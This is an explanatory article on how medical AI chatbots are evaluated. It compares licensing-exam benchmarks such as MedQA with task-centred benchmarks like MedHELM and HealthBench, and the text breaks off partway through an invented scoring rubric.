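# Exam benchmarks and task-centred evaluation of medical AI: why test scores may not predict usefulness to people

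## Medical exam benchmarks and what it would mean for a chatbot to be useful

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that answers written requests in prose. Most of the training consists of predicting the next word, and a model that does this well can reproduce and recombine much of the text's content, including its medical content. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT is an LLM with a chat interface. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a fixed scoring rule. The best-known medical benchmarks consist of questions from doctors' licensing exams, and the leading models have scored close to or above human experts on the most popular of these since 2023.

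Members of the public have started asking these programs about their symptoms. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by a US health policy organisation, found that 32% of American adults had done so in the past year. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that, by the company's own count, more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare. In the June survey behind Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a quarter of US adults said they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% said they use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Nearly all the chatbot health users among the survey's 3,488 respondents found the information at least somewhat helpful.

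Satisfaction is a poor measure of a medical chatbot's usefulness, because a person can find an answer helpful even when acting on it would be a mistake. A stricter measure is utility, which is how much using the chatbot changes a person's ability to reach a goal, such as getting the right care in time for chest pain. Exam scores measure how well the model answers questions with no patient involved. They might still predict utility well, but that needs to be tested by experiment.

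### The exam and the benchmark

Most doctors must pass a series of exams called the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) before they can practise in the US. MedQA is a benchmark in the style of the USMLE. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected exam questions from the US, mainland China and Taiwan. Most researchers now use "MedQA" to mean the English part, which has 12,723 questions. The questions came from real exams and mock tests, all freely accessible online, so a MedQA score is not strictly a USMLE score. The team shuffled the answer options and deleted one wrong option at random from each US question, leaving one right answer and three wrong ones. They set aside 1,273 questions for testing and kept the rest for training and developing models.

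Some MedQA questions ask for a single fact. Others describe a patient, often in a hundred words or more, and ask for the likeliest diagnosis, the best treatment, the next test or the mechanism of the disease. Here is an invented example of the longer kind:

> A 34-year-old woman comes to the emergency department because of sharp right-sided chest pain and shortness of breath that began 6 hours ago. The pain worsens when she breathes in. Ten days ago she underwent surgery to repair a ligament in her left knee. Her only regular medication is a combined oral contraceptive. Her temperature is 37.3 °C, pulse 114/min, respirations 24/min, blood pressure 118/74 mm Hg and oxygen saturation 92% on room air. The lungs are clear on auscultation. The left calf is swollen and tender. A chest x-ray shows no abnormalities. Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?
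>
> A. Pneumothorax
> B. Pulmonary embolism
> C. Costochondritis
> D. Lobar pneumonia

The answer is B, a blood clot that has travelled from the leg to the lung. Recent surgery, the contraceptive pill and the swollen calf all point to a clot. The clear x-ray counts against a collapsed lung or pneumonia, and an inflamed rib joint would not lower the oxygen level.

### How a score comes about

The tester sends the model the question with its options, and a script picks the chosen letter out of the reply and compares it with the answer key. A right letter earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA*, a published record of how 13 models answered 1,000 of these questions, is accordingly a large grid of ones and zeros. Accuracy is the share of ones:

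accuracy = questions answered correctly ÷ questions asked

A model that gets 1,205 of the 1,273 test questions right scores 94.7%, and guessing would score about 25%. Researchers compare these scores with an approximate human pass mark of 60%, as Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) did in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. A common reference score for human experts is 87%.

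Testers also choose how to present the question. In five-shot prompting, which Bean and colleagues used, the model sees five other questions with their correct answers before the test question. These examples give it a pattern to continue, so that it replies in the expected form, but they don't retrain it. A variant called chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning before it chooses a letter, and many recent models do this without being asked.

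These choices can matter a lot, even on a multiple-choice test. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports a MedQA score of 89.9% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The same model scores 43.3% in Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a ranking by a company that tests models. Vals AI drew its own sample of 2,000 questions and also ran versions with racial stereotypes added, but neither is likely to explain a gap of more than 46 points. The prompt, or the script that reads the replies, is a more likely cause. Command R+, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, is last in the same ranking with 2.65%, about a tenth of what guessing would score. Vals AI noted that Command R+ had trouble formatting its answers as required and sometimes left out the letter. A very low score can therefore result from a formatting problem and be a poor measure of the model's medical knowledge.

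### Scores from 2020 to 2026

When Jin and colleagues released MedQA in 2020, the best method they tried got 36.7% of the English test questions right. It searched 18 medical textbooks for relevant passages and passed them to a reading model. By 2022, the best model trained specially for the task had reached 50.3%. That same year, Codex, an OpenAI model built mainly for writing computer code, got 60.2% with five worked examples in the prompt, just over the pass mark. ChatGPT came out that November, and two teams soon found that it could reach passing or near-passing scores on USMLE questions. According to the review *Generative artificial intelligence in medical education*, those two results led to many similar tests worldwide in other specialties and languages.

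In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.1% on MedQA, and Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model adapted to medicine, scored 86.5%. Both were within a percentage point of the expert figure. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, reached 96%. When Vals AI last updated its ranking, on 16 April 2026, the top ten models were within 0.7 points of one another, led by o1 at 96.5%, although o1 was by then well over a year old. The company has since stopped running the test on new models because the scores no longer separate them.

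The most recent measurements come from Nananukul and Kejriwal, who tested fourteen models in September 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna tied for first at 94.7% on the full test set of 1,273 US licensing questions. (The slightly higher figures from Vals AI are based on a different sample.) All fourteen models passed. Even Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware, scored 91.9%, well above GPT-4's score in 2023. These results leave little room for improvement on the US licensing questions, but on MedMCQA, a benchmark drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, the best model scored 83.8%, compared with 90% for human experts.

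### What an evaluation can score

The woman in the invented question would not describe herself in that way. At home, before anyone has examined her, she might type something like this:

> hi, since this morning i get a stabbing pain on my right side when i breathe in. think ive pulled something from being on crutches. bit out of breath too but ive hardly moved for a week. can i take ibuprofen on top of the codeine they gave me?

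The illness is the same, but her message leaves out nearly all the evidence. It gives no pulse, oxygen level or x-ray. She doesn't mention the pill because she has no reason to think it relevant, and she may not have looked at her calf. She mentions crutches and codeine, which imply the operation, but not the operation itself. She has her own theory, which is wrong, and she asks about painkillers. There are also no four options that include the right answer. She needs a diagnosis less than a clear instruction to get emergency care now, perhaps after a question or two about her leg, and she has to believe that instruction and follow it.

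An evaluator could score four different things in this story. The first is the model's answer to a question, here whether it picks B in the exam version. The second is its work on a clinical task, such as summarising her notes for the surgeon or replying to the message as she typed it, with doctors judging whether the reply would send her to hospital. The third is what a person using the model decides, such as whether she calls an ambulance or takes an ibuprofen and lies down. The fourth is the patient's outcome, which depends on whether doctors treat the clot in time and she recovers. Success on one doesn't guarantee success on the next. A model can pick B in the exam but answer only the ibuprofen question when given her message, or it can write an excellent reply that she doesn't finish reading.

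Benchmark-based evaluation scores a model's output on a fixed set of items, usually its answers to exam questions, which are the first of the four. Task-centred evaluation starts from a job someone needs done and scores how well it gets done, so it begins with the second and can extend to the third and fourth. Human-centred evaluation is the part of task-centred evaluation in which real people use the system, and it scores their decisions or outcomes, the third and fourth.

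The first two categories overlap, because a benchmark can consist of tasks. In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) list six groups of medical benchmarks, of which exam questions are only one. The others cover summarising clinical text, answering from retrieved documents, extracting information from notes, supporting decisions and holding a conversation. Ye and colleagues see exam questions as an easy way to check the breadth of a model's factual knowledge, suited to tools that explain medicine in general terms and give no personal advice. The dispute over medical AI testing is therefore about how much anyone can conclude from exam benchmarks in particular, and whether even a good task benchmark can replace tests with people.

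Most testing so far has been exam-based. Few studies have looked at whether models can write prescriptions, summarise conversations or talk with patients, and only 5% of the studies in one review used real patient data, according to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*.

### Measuring a difference that people experience

Measuring a chatbot's usefulness means comparing how people do with it to how they would have done without it. The standard method is a randomised trial, which assigns participants by chance to use the chatbot or not, so that the groups are alike on average in every other respect. The control group does without the chatbot or uses whatever they would normally use. Bean and colleagues ran such an experiment at Oxford, in which 1,298 UK adults judged written patient cases and the control group mostly relied on internet searches or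 their own knowledge.

Almost every report of such work uses two statistical terms. A 95% confidence interval is a range around a measured result, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. The two leading models scored 94.7% on MedQA, with a confidence interval of 93.3% to 95.8%. The odds of an event are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. Suppose 60 of 100 chatbot users choose the right level of care, compared with 50 of 100 people in the control group. The odds are 60/40, or 1.5, for the chatbot users and 50/50, or 1, for the control group, so the odds ratio is 1.5. Only 1.2 times as many chatbot users chose correctly, but the odds ratio is easily misread as meaning 1.5 times as many. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference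 between the groups, so if the confidence interval includes 1, the study hasn't ruled out that the chatbot made no difference.

### From a high score to better health

Few people would say outright that a model must be good for patients because it passed an exam. The inference does its work more quietly. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how to audit AI systems, told Science News that much of the optimism about medical LLMs was "anchored to these medical exam test benchmarks" and was now turning into deployments. Written out in full, the reasoning needs four premises:

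1. A high exam score shows medical competence.
2. That competence holds on real clinical tasks and in real wording, such as the message about crutches and codeine.
3. People can draw the competence out of the model and act on what it tells them.
4. The better decisions that result improve people's health.

The first premise concerns what the exam measures. Objections include the suspicion that models have seen the questions before and that the answer options help them answer correctly. The second premise is also about the model, and researchers can test it without recruiting patients. The third is about the model and its user together, and the user may leave out the symptom that matters. The fourth can fail even when the first three hold, since many complaints get better whatever the patient decides, and a correct decision to see a doctor helps little if no appointment is available. Evidence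 on this fourth premise was slow to arrive. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 benchmarks, cites a count of only four peer-reviewed studies of LLMs in use in clinical workflows, all from 2024 and 2025.

If any of these premises fails, a high exam score no longer shows that a chatbot benefits people. The chatbot could still be useful, because it may help in ways exams don't measure, such as by being patient or available at three in the morning. Researchers also don't have to establish the premises in order. A good trial showing that patients who use a chatbot end up healthier would establish the benefit for that chatbot and those patients, and its exam score would hardly matter. But trials are slow and models change every few months, which is why the case for chatbots relies so heavily on the first premise.

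## What a score on licensing-exam questions measures

Societies already accept that a high exam score shows medical competence in people. Regulators let graduates treat patients partly because they have passed an exam. Competence is what psychologists call a construct, a quality that can't be observed directly, so examiners test for signs of it, such as knowing which drug to give. Construct validity is how well a test measures the quality its users say it measures, and predictive validity is how well its scores forecast performance in the setting of interest.

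Suppose one medical graduate scores 85% on a licensing exam and another scores 65%. If graduates with higher scores go on to make fewer mistakes on the wards, the exam has predictive validity. If the first graduate knows no more medicine than the second and only had better coaching in exam technique, the exam has a problem with construct validity, because the extra 20 points measure the coaching. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that checked predictive validity by comparing doctors' USMLE scores with their long-term professional success.

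A written exam can be informative about a human doctor because nearly everyone who sits it has also spent years in supervised practice, examining patients and having their mistakes corrected by senior colleagues. Even so, regulators don't rely on the written exam alone. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) points out that graduates in the UK take both a multiple-choice test of applied knowledge and a practical assessment, in which they respond to situations that might occur in medical practice.

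A model with the same score may have learned from more textbooks than any student could finish, but it has had none of the bedside practice that examiners can take for granted in a person. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exams serve the same purpose for models as for people. Exam scores could still measure a model's competence well, but the evidence for that has to come from studies of models.

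### Questions the model may have seen before

LLMs learn from text on the internet, where MedQA's questions have been freely available for years. When test questions appear in a model's training data, researchers call it contamination. A contaminated model may simply recall an answer, in which case its score overstates how well it would do with a new patient. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination, because the training data of most leading models is secret. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025), a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, cites a warning from programming, where the performance of 51 models fell by an average of 39.4% when researchers made subtle changes to a benchmark.

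Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for contamination in MedQA and two similar benchmarks by showing twelve models only the answer options and asking them to write the missing question. The best models produced a matching question about a quarter of the time. A list of four antibiotics, for example, gives away much of what a question is about, so a match need not mean that the model had memorised the question. Two independent runs of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, inspected 120 of the matches. Both rated 107 of them as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. The twelve models also tried to complete the exact wording of 180 questions after seeing the first half of each. They came close in only 10 of 2,160 attempts, even when the prompt named the benchmark.

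The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much contamination could raise scores. The twelve models averaged 82.3% on all the questions and 81.0% on those they could not reconstruct, so excluding every question that a model might have recognised lowers the average by only 1.3 percentage points.

Another approach is to write a new exam. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) had a leading model from each of six companies write 50 difficult questions. They kept a question only if at least four of the six models judged it logically sound and medically accurate. They found no exact or near-duplicate matches with MedQA or other public question sets. The six models scored between 85.7% and 91.7%, and five physicians scored 85.6% on a sample of 90 questions. Because the models wrote and vetted the exam they then took, it may have favoured topics and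 phrasing that suit them. But leaked answers can't easily explain these scores, and together the two studies make contamination a weak explanation for the high scores on MedQA.

### Help from the answer options

A multiple-choice question shows the correct answer among its options, even if nobody has leaked it. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how much models depend on seeing it. They replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", a technique that Salido, Gonzalo and Marco had proposed in *None of the Others* (2025) to tell reasoning from memorisation. A clinician checked whether the new option was correct, which left 68 questions. In the invented question about chest pain, option B would no longer mention a blood clot. A model that had worked out the diagnosis should still choose B,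 because the other three options are still wrong.

Six models answered both versions of the 68 questions, writing out their reasoning each time, and all six did worse on the modified version. The two models built to reason at length had the smallest drops, DeepSeek-R1 from 92.6% to 83.8% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest, from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

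Bedi and colleagues take these drops as a sign that the models match familiar patterns when they should be reasoning. The models probably picked whichever option fitted the case best, which works only when the right answer is on the list. If they had ruled out wrong options one at a time, they would have done well, since all the wrong options were still there.

A good reply is that choosing "none of the other answers" is harder for anyone, because it requires confidence that every other option is wrong, whereas the original question only requires comparing the options. No doctors took the modified test, so nobody knows how far their scores would have fallen. The sample was also small, and the confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from about 3 to 19 points.

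All six of those models are now old. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested newer ones with a different design. They deleted the correct option from 250 MedQA questions without replacing it, mixed these with 250 intact questions and told the models that they could abstain. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a wrong option in 55% of the altered questions, GPT-5.4 in 64% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 81%. Telling the models to abstain unless highly confident reduced the rates for the five models tested to between 29% and 65%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 2025 drops, because here nothing in the question indicated that the correct answer was missing. They do show that newer models still tend to choose the best available option even when none is correct.

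A simpler test is to remove the options altogether. When Nananukul and Kejriwal did this, the average MedQA score of their twelve models fell from 88.0% to 59.3%. Lucky guesses explain little of the difference. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

For a score of 88%, *k* is 84%, so guessing would account for only 4 of the nearly 29 points. Some of the rest reflects a real difference between recognising an answer and producing one, and some arises because the questions were written to go with options. For example, one dental question in the wider set calls only for "the true statement" about a type of molar, and without the options many statements would be correct. The fall is therefore an upper estimate of how much the options inflate the score.

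Researchers have also written new questions to test whether models rely on pattern matching. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes a set of clinical scenarios in which the familiar response is wrong. Models from several leading companies did poorly compared with physicians and were overconfident about their answers. According to Prem and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 scored 52% on this test and five physicians averaged 66%, so physicians also missed about a third of the questions.

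### Cases with the facts already chosen

The writer of an exam question decides which facts matter. In the chest-pain question, someone has already examined the patient's calf, ordered the x-ray and left out her theory about the crutches. Real records are longer and messier. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) gave models real hospital records, and Alaa and colleagues cite the results as evidence that LLMs are easily distracted. The study is best read as an early warning, because the models it tested are now more than two years old.

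Alaa and colleagues tried to measure MedQA's predictive validity with hospital records. They took the correct answer to each question, which was either a drug or a diagnosis, and searched a large academic hospital's records for ten patients whose doctors had written the same drug or diagnosis in their plan. Each model then faced both the exam questions and the matched patients. The main measure was

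α = P(correct on a matched patient | correct on the exam question)

where the bar means "given that". If exam success predicted clinical success perfectly, α would be 1. The table shows four of the seven models, including the ones with the highest and lowest exam scores. The last column follows from the other three.

| Model | MedQA | Real patients, overall | After a right exam answer (α) | After a wrong exam answer |
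|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | about 11% |

Alaa and colleagues compare α with overall accuracy on real patients and conclude that a right exam answer adds little. This somewhat understates what a right answer adds, because the overall figure already includes the patients matched to correctly answered questions. A better comparison is with accuracy after a wrong exam answer, which for Llama 3 is (0.48 − 0.56 × 0.54) ÷ 0.46, or about 39%. By that measure, a right exam answer made success with a matched patient noticeably more likely for every model in the table except GPT-4. But even after a right exam answer, no model did better than 56% with the patients. The ranking also changed, with GPT-4 scoring 17 points higher than Llama 3 on the exam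 but 20 points lower on the records.

The experiment was a proof of concept. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and its exam score was 15 points below the 86.1% usually reported for it, so the set-up may not have suited the model. Two patients on the same drug may also have little else in common.

Later studies of newer models have had mixed results. Rao and colleagues at the hospital group Mass General Brigham tested 21 models on 29 standardised cases during 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that the models received each case in stages and that medical students marked every stage against a reference manual. The final stage, when a model has all the relevant information, resembles a licensing question. Technology Networks reported that every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time at that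 stage, but that all did poorly at the earlier steps of listing possible diagnoses and planning tests.

However, Handler and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues as evidence that advanced models can outperform clinicians on several reasoning tasks, including real emergency cases. A commentator writing as allenlimd notes in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the AI's advantage was clearest when patients had just arrived and shrank as more information came in. That seems to contradict the results of Rao and colleagues. The commentator attributes the difference to some marking schemes rewarding long lists of possible diagnoses, which models produce easily. In addition, most of the experiments in the *Science* paper compared the AI with doctors from earlier studies.

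*ClinEdge* (2026) reports poor results for seven AI systems on real patient cases, but experienced clinicians had picked each case because it contained a feature they expected to defeat pattern matching. The results show that current systems fail with some real patients, but not how common such patients are.

The best argument for testing medical AI on tidy cases is that some users will supply them. A doctor who types a careful summary into a chatbot has already examined the patient and selected the relevant details, so the input looks much like an exam question. A patient at home cannot do the same, so how well an exam score predicts a chatbot's usefulness depends on who is using it.

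Deborah Raji and colleagues made the broader argument against exam benchmarks in *NEJM AI*. Raji, who also worked on the study by Alaa and colleagues, told Science News that tests which misrepresent the task can miss failures that appear in use. People then decide to deploy a system based on information that doesn't represent where it will be used, which she said "leads to a lot of hubris". She would start by interviewing practitioners about their workflow and collecting the questions people ask in pilot projects. She also favours red teaming, in which a group deliberately tries to make the system fail.

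The research literature partly supports her. The review mentioned earlier, in which only 5% of studies used real patient data, covered 519 studies of medical LLMs published between January 2022 and February 2024. The most common task, in 44.5% of studies, was testing medical knowledge, for example with licensing questions. Accuracy was the main measure in 95.4% of studies, and only 1.2% assessed whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right. However, the reviewers sorted the studies mostly by title and abstract, and their search ended almost three years ago. Influential papers may also use real patient data more often than the rest, since Alaa and colleagues found that 40% of the 100 most cited papers on medical LLMs used hospital data.

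### Errors that an average hides

Accuracy gives every question the same weight, although some mistakes in medicine do much more harm than others. Suppose two models each get 95 of 100 questions right. The first makes five harmless mistakes, such as naming the wrong enzyme. The second makes four harmless mistakes and sends home a patient with a blood clot. If a harmless mistake has a severity of 1 and the missed clot a severity of 100, the average harm per question is 5 ÷ 100 = 0.05 for the first model and 104 ÷ 100 = 1.04 for the second, about twenty times as high despite the same accuracy.

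Sun and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 passed the Japanese medical licensing exam in 2023, but LLMs sometimes chose prohibited options, which are actions a doctor must strictly avoid. They conclude that an aggregate score lacks explanatory power, because it doesn't show what kinds of mistake a model makes or where it is weak. They add that it lacks predictive power, because a score of 95% doesn't show how the model will handle a particular patient, and it is even less useful for predicting performance on tasks that weren't in the benchmark. This matters more for a chatbot than for older medical software, because users can give a chatbot new tasks at any time. Sun and colleagues would keep benchmarks but use methods from psychological testing to measure separate abilities.

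Part of this criticism can be answered without changing the exam. If someone marks the dangerous options in advance, the same answer sheets can be used to count dangerous mistakes as well as to calculate an average. Newer models also make fewer mistakes of every kind. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored above 95% on the Japanese exam. Their main errors were selecting too many options and confusing left with right on scans. Confusing left with right could be serious for a patient awaiting surgery.

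A script that checks only the chosen letter would also give full marks to a correct answer that cites an invented source. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 did better than the average senior trainee on a postgraduate orthopaedic exam, but it invented or misrepresented a third of the references it gave, and did so even when its answer was right.

More detailed marking doesn't solve the problem if the marks are then averaged. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) reports a test of three leading models on five difficult scenarios. Clinicians wrote the scenarios and marked the answers against a list of criteria. The models earned nearly full marks for style and for following instructions, but met only 32% to 42% of the criteria that the clinicians considered critical. Five scenarios are too few for the exact percentages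 to mean much, but the results show how high marks on easy criteria can offset failure on the most important ones.

### What a failing score rules out

Exam benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to repeat. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid $60.60 in total for twelve models to answer 3,076 multiple-choice questions. A script marks the answers, so the result doesn't depend on an examiner's judgment, and anyone can repeat the test. Garcia and colleagues consider the main advantage of these benchmarks to be that developers and buyers can compare models directly on the same data and measure.

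A low score is also informative. Unless a formatting problem caused it, the model lacks knowledge it needs. For example, a model that doesn't know that a swollen calf and chest pain suggest a clot can't be relied on to warn a patient who has both. Passing is in this sense necessary for competence, but that doesn't make it sufficient.

A licensing exam becomes less useful as a certificate when more incompetent models pass it, even if the questions are excellent. Suppose 200 models take the exam, and half of them are competent enough for some clinical job. If 99 of the competent models and 95 of the incompetent ones pass, then 51% of the passing models are competent, compared with 50% of the original group, so a buyer learns almost nothing from a pass. Only one of the six models that fail is competent, so a failure is a strong reason to reject a model.

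In tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal, even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passed MedQA with 67.5%, though few people would consider that score reason enough to take its medical advice. Without the answer options, it got 35.1% of the same questions right.

People can also interpret exam results inconsistently. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, recalls that OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, announced the first perfect score by an AI on the USMLE. He asks whether people would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative of real medicine if the tool had done badly. Anyone who would have done so should not make much of the perfect score. But it is consistent to take failures seriously and be unimpressed by passes, for the reason the 200 models illustrate.

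### Comparing models near the ceiling

A test can rank models only by questions that some get right and others get wrong. On 52% of the MedQA questions, all twelve models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison answered correctly, so those questions don't help rank them. The first- and fourth-placed models scored 94.7% and 94.0%, a difference of nine questions out of 1,273, and their confidence intervals overlap.

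Faulty answer keys add to the uncertainty. In that study, every model missed the same 107 questions across the four benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the official answers to these questions and judged 65 of them wrong, outdated or open to dispute. If that audit is right, a model could score 100% only by giving some faulty answers.

The ceiling also makes progress look smaller than it is. According to *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026), GPT-5 scored 95.8% on MedQA, 4.8 points more than GPT-4o. The largest possible gain was nine points. On the reasoning questions of MedXpertQA, a harder benchmark, GPT-5 scored about 26 points more than GPT-4o.

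New questions don't necessarily make it easier to tell models apart. The six models that took the exam by Prem and colleagues scored within six points of one another, and the differences were not statistically significant. With 300 questions, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about nine points or more. A longer exam would detect smaller gaps, and a harder one might produce larger gaps.

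Changing a test's format can reveal differences between models that the standard format doesn't show. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus tied for first place on MedQA, but when Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 76.5% and Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 70.2%.

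## Benchmarks built from clinical tasks and real questions

The second premise in the argument for medical chatbots is that competence holds on real clinical tasks. Several teams have tested this with benchmarks made from the work itself rather than exam questions, such as notes to summarise, risks to calculate and messages to answer. *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), likens judging a model's clinical readiness by exam scores alone to judging a driver by a written test on traffic rules. The article introduced MedHELM, a collection of benchmarks covering the work of doctors, nurses, researchers and office staff.

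### MedHELM's list of tasks

To choose what to test in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) started with the tasks in the review of 519 studies mentioned earlier. A clinician helped them sort these into 98 tasks in 21 groups. To check their five broader categories, they asked 29 practising clinicians from 14 specialties to assign each group to one of them, and 96.7% of the clinicians' choices matched the team's. The clinicians also rated the list's coverage of routine medical work at 4.21 out of 5 and wrote 107 comments, which the team used to extend the list to 121 tasks in 22 groups.

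The clinicians therefore corrected a draft that reflected what researchers had already studied. A task that no researcher had thought to test could get onto the list only if a clinician noticed it was missing.

The table gives an example from each category and the range of average scores for nine models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Category | Example of a task | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | Listing possible diagnoses | 0.63–0.77 |
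| Clinical note generation | Writing a discharge summary | 0.74–0.85 |
| Patient communication and education | Drafting a reply to a patient's message | 0.76–0.89 |
| Medical research assistance | Matching patients to clinical trials | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | Assigning billing codes | 0.53–0.63 |

The team matched the list with 37 benchmarks, of which 19 already existed. Most of the 13 new ones use health records. The team keeps 14 of the 37 private, partly to keep the questions out of training data. Fifteen of the 22 task groups have only one benchmark each, so coverage is limited in places.

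Each item has a context, an instruction, a scoring method and usually a reference answer. In an example from Stanford HAI, the context is a note about a 70-year-old man and the instruction is to calculate his HAS-BLED score, a count of risk factors for serious bleeding. He gets one point each for uncontrolled blood pressure, unstable clotting tests, an earlier bleed that required a transfusion, and his age. He drinks no alcohol, takes no aspirin and has normal liver tests, so the answer is 4. A script marks any other number wrong. GPT-4o answered 4, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, answered 3.

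A script can't mark a discharge summary in this way. Older automatic methods count the words or phrases that a model's text shares with a reference text, but a summary can share nearly every word with the reference and still leave out "fever". MedHELM uses a jury of three LLMs to score the 13 benchmarks that call for free text. Each juror rates the text from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the score is the average.

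The categories are hard to compare because they are scored differently. Juries mark all the note-writing benchmarks and none of the administrative ones, where an answer is either right or wrong. The jurors' average ratings were 4.7 to 5.0 for clarity and 3.4 to 3.8 for completeness, so clear writing raised the scores for notes. The table is therefore weak evidence that models are better at writing notes than at administration.

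### Exam rank and task rank

MedQA is one of the 37 benchmarks, so we can compare the models' exam ranking with their overall ranking. In the table below, a model's win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons it won against the other eight models across all the benchmarks.

| Model | MedQA | Win rate on MedHELM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 86% | 66% |
| o3-mini | 92% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 63% |
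| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77% | 23% |

The two rankings are similar. The same five models take the top five places in both, and the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, is about 0.8. The models that move the most are GPT-4o, which falls from second on the exam to fifth overall, and GPT-4o mini, which rises from last to seventh. Some of the 37 benchmarks are themselves exams, but too few to produce the agreement on their own.

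Bedi, Cui and colleagues emphasise much larger shifts, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash falling from the 86th percentile to the 44th. These shifts come from comparing MedHELM with general-use leaderboards, which barely cover medicine. They are a reason not to choose a medical model by its general reputation, but they don't show that exam rank is uninformative.

The exam score is a much worse guide to how well a model does a particular job. o3-mini got 92% on MedQA but 34% on the benchmark with the bleeding-risk question, a set of similar calculations from patient notes. The best of the nine models got 35%. None scored higher than 35% at assigning billing codes or at turning a researcher's question into a database query, although these tasks use other scoring methods. A hospital could have used MedQA to pick a good model from the nine and still have bought one that got most of the calculations wrong.

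All nine models are now old. GPT-5 led the MedHELM leaderboard on 5 February 2026 with a win rate of 70.3%, just ahead of o4-mini with 69.7%, according to the forecasting website Good Judgment Open (2026). Win rates don't measure how much models have improved, because a model's rate depends on which others are on the leaderboard.

Results from a second large collection, *BRIDGE*, also suggest that models do worse on clinical tasks than on exams. Developed by Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, it has 87 tasks in nine languages, all built from real clinical text, and its leaderboard covered 107 models by April 2026. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that top models can score about 92 on medical exams but reached only 44.8% on these tasks. The size of that gap is hard to interpret because extracting every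 drug from a note leaves more room for partial failure than choosing among four options.

### HealthBench and a worked rubric

MedHELM mostly covers work inside a health system, whereas OpenAI built HealthBench, released in May 2025, around conversations about health. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped develop it. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model writes the next reply. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric, a list of criteria that add points for good features of the reply and subtract points for harmful ones.

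The invented rubric below is for the message from the woman who wanted to take ibuprofen for her chest pain. Reply A tells her to call an ambulance because she may have a clot in her lung, and says nothing about painkillers. Reply B mentions the possible clot, asks about her legs and answers the question about ibuprofen, but suggests she bring up the pain at her next appointment.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
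|---|---|---|---|
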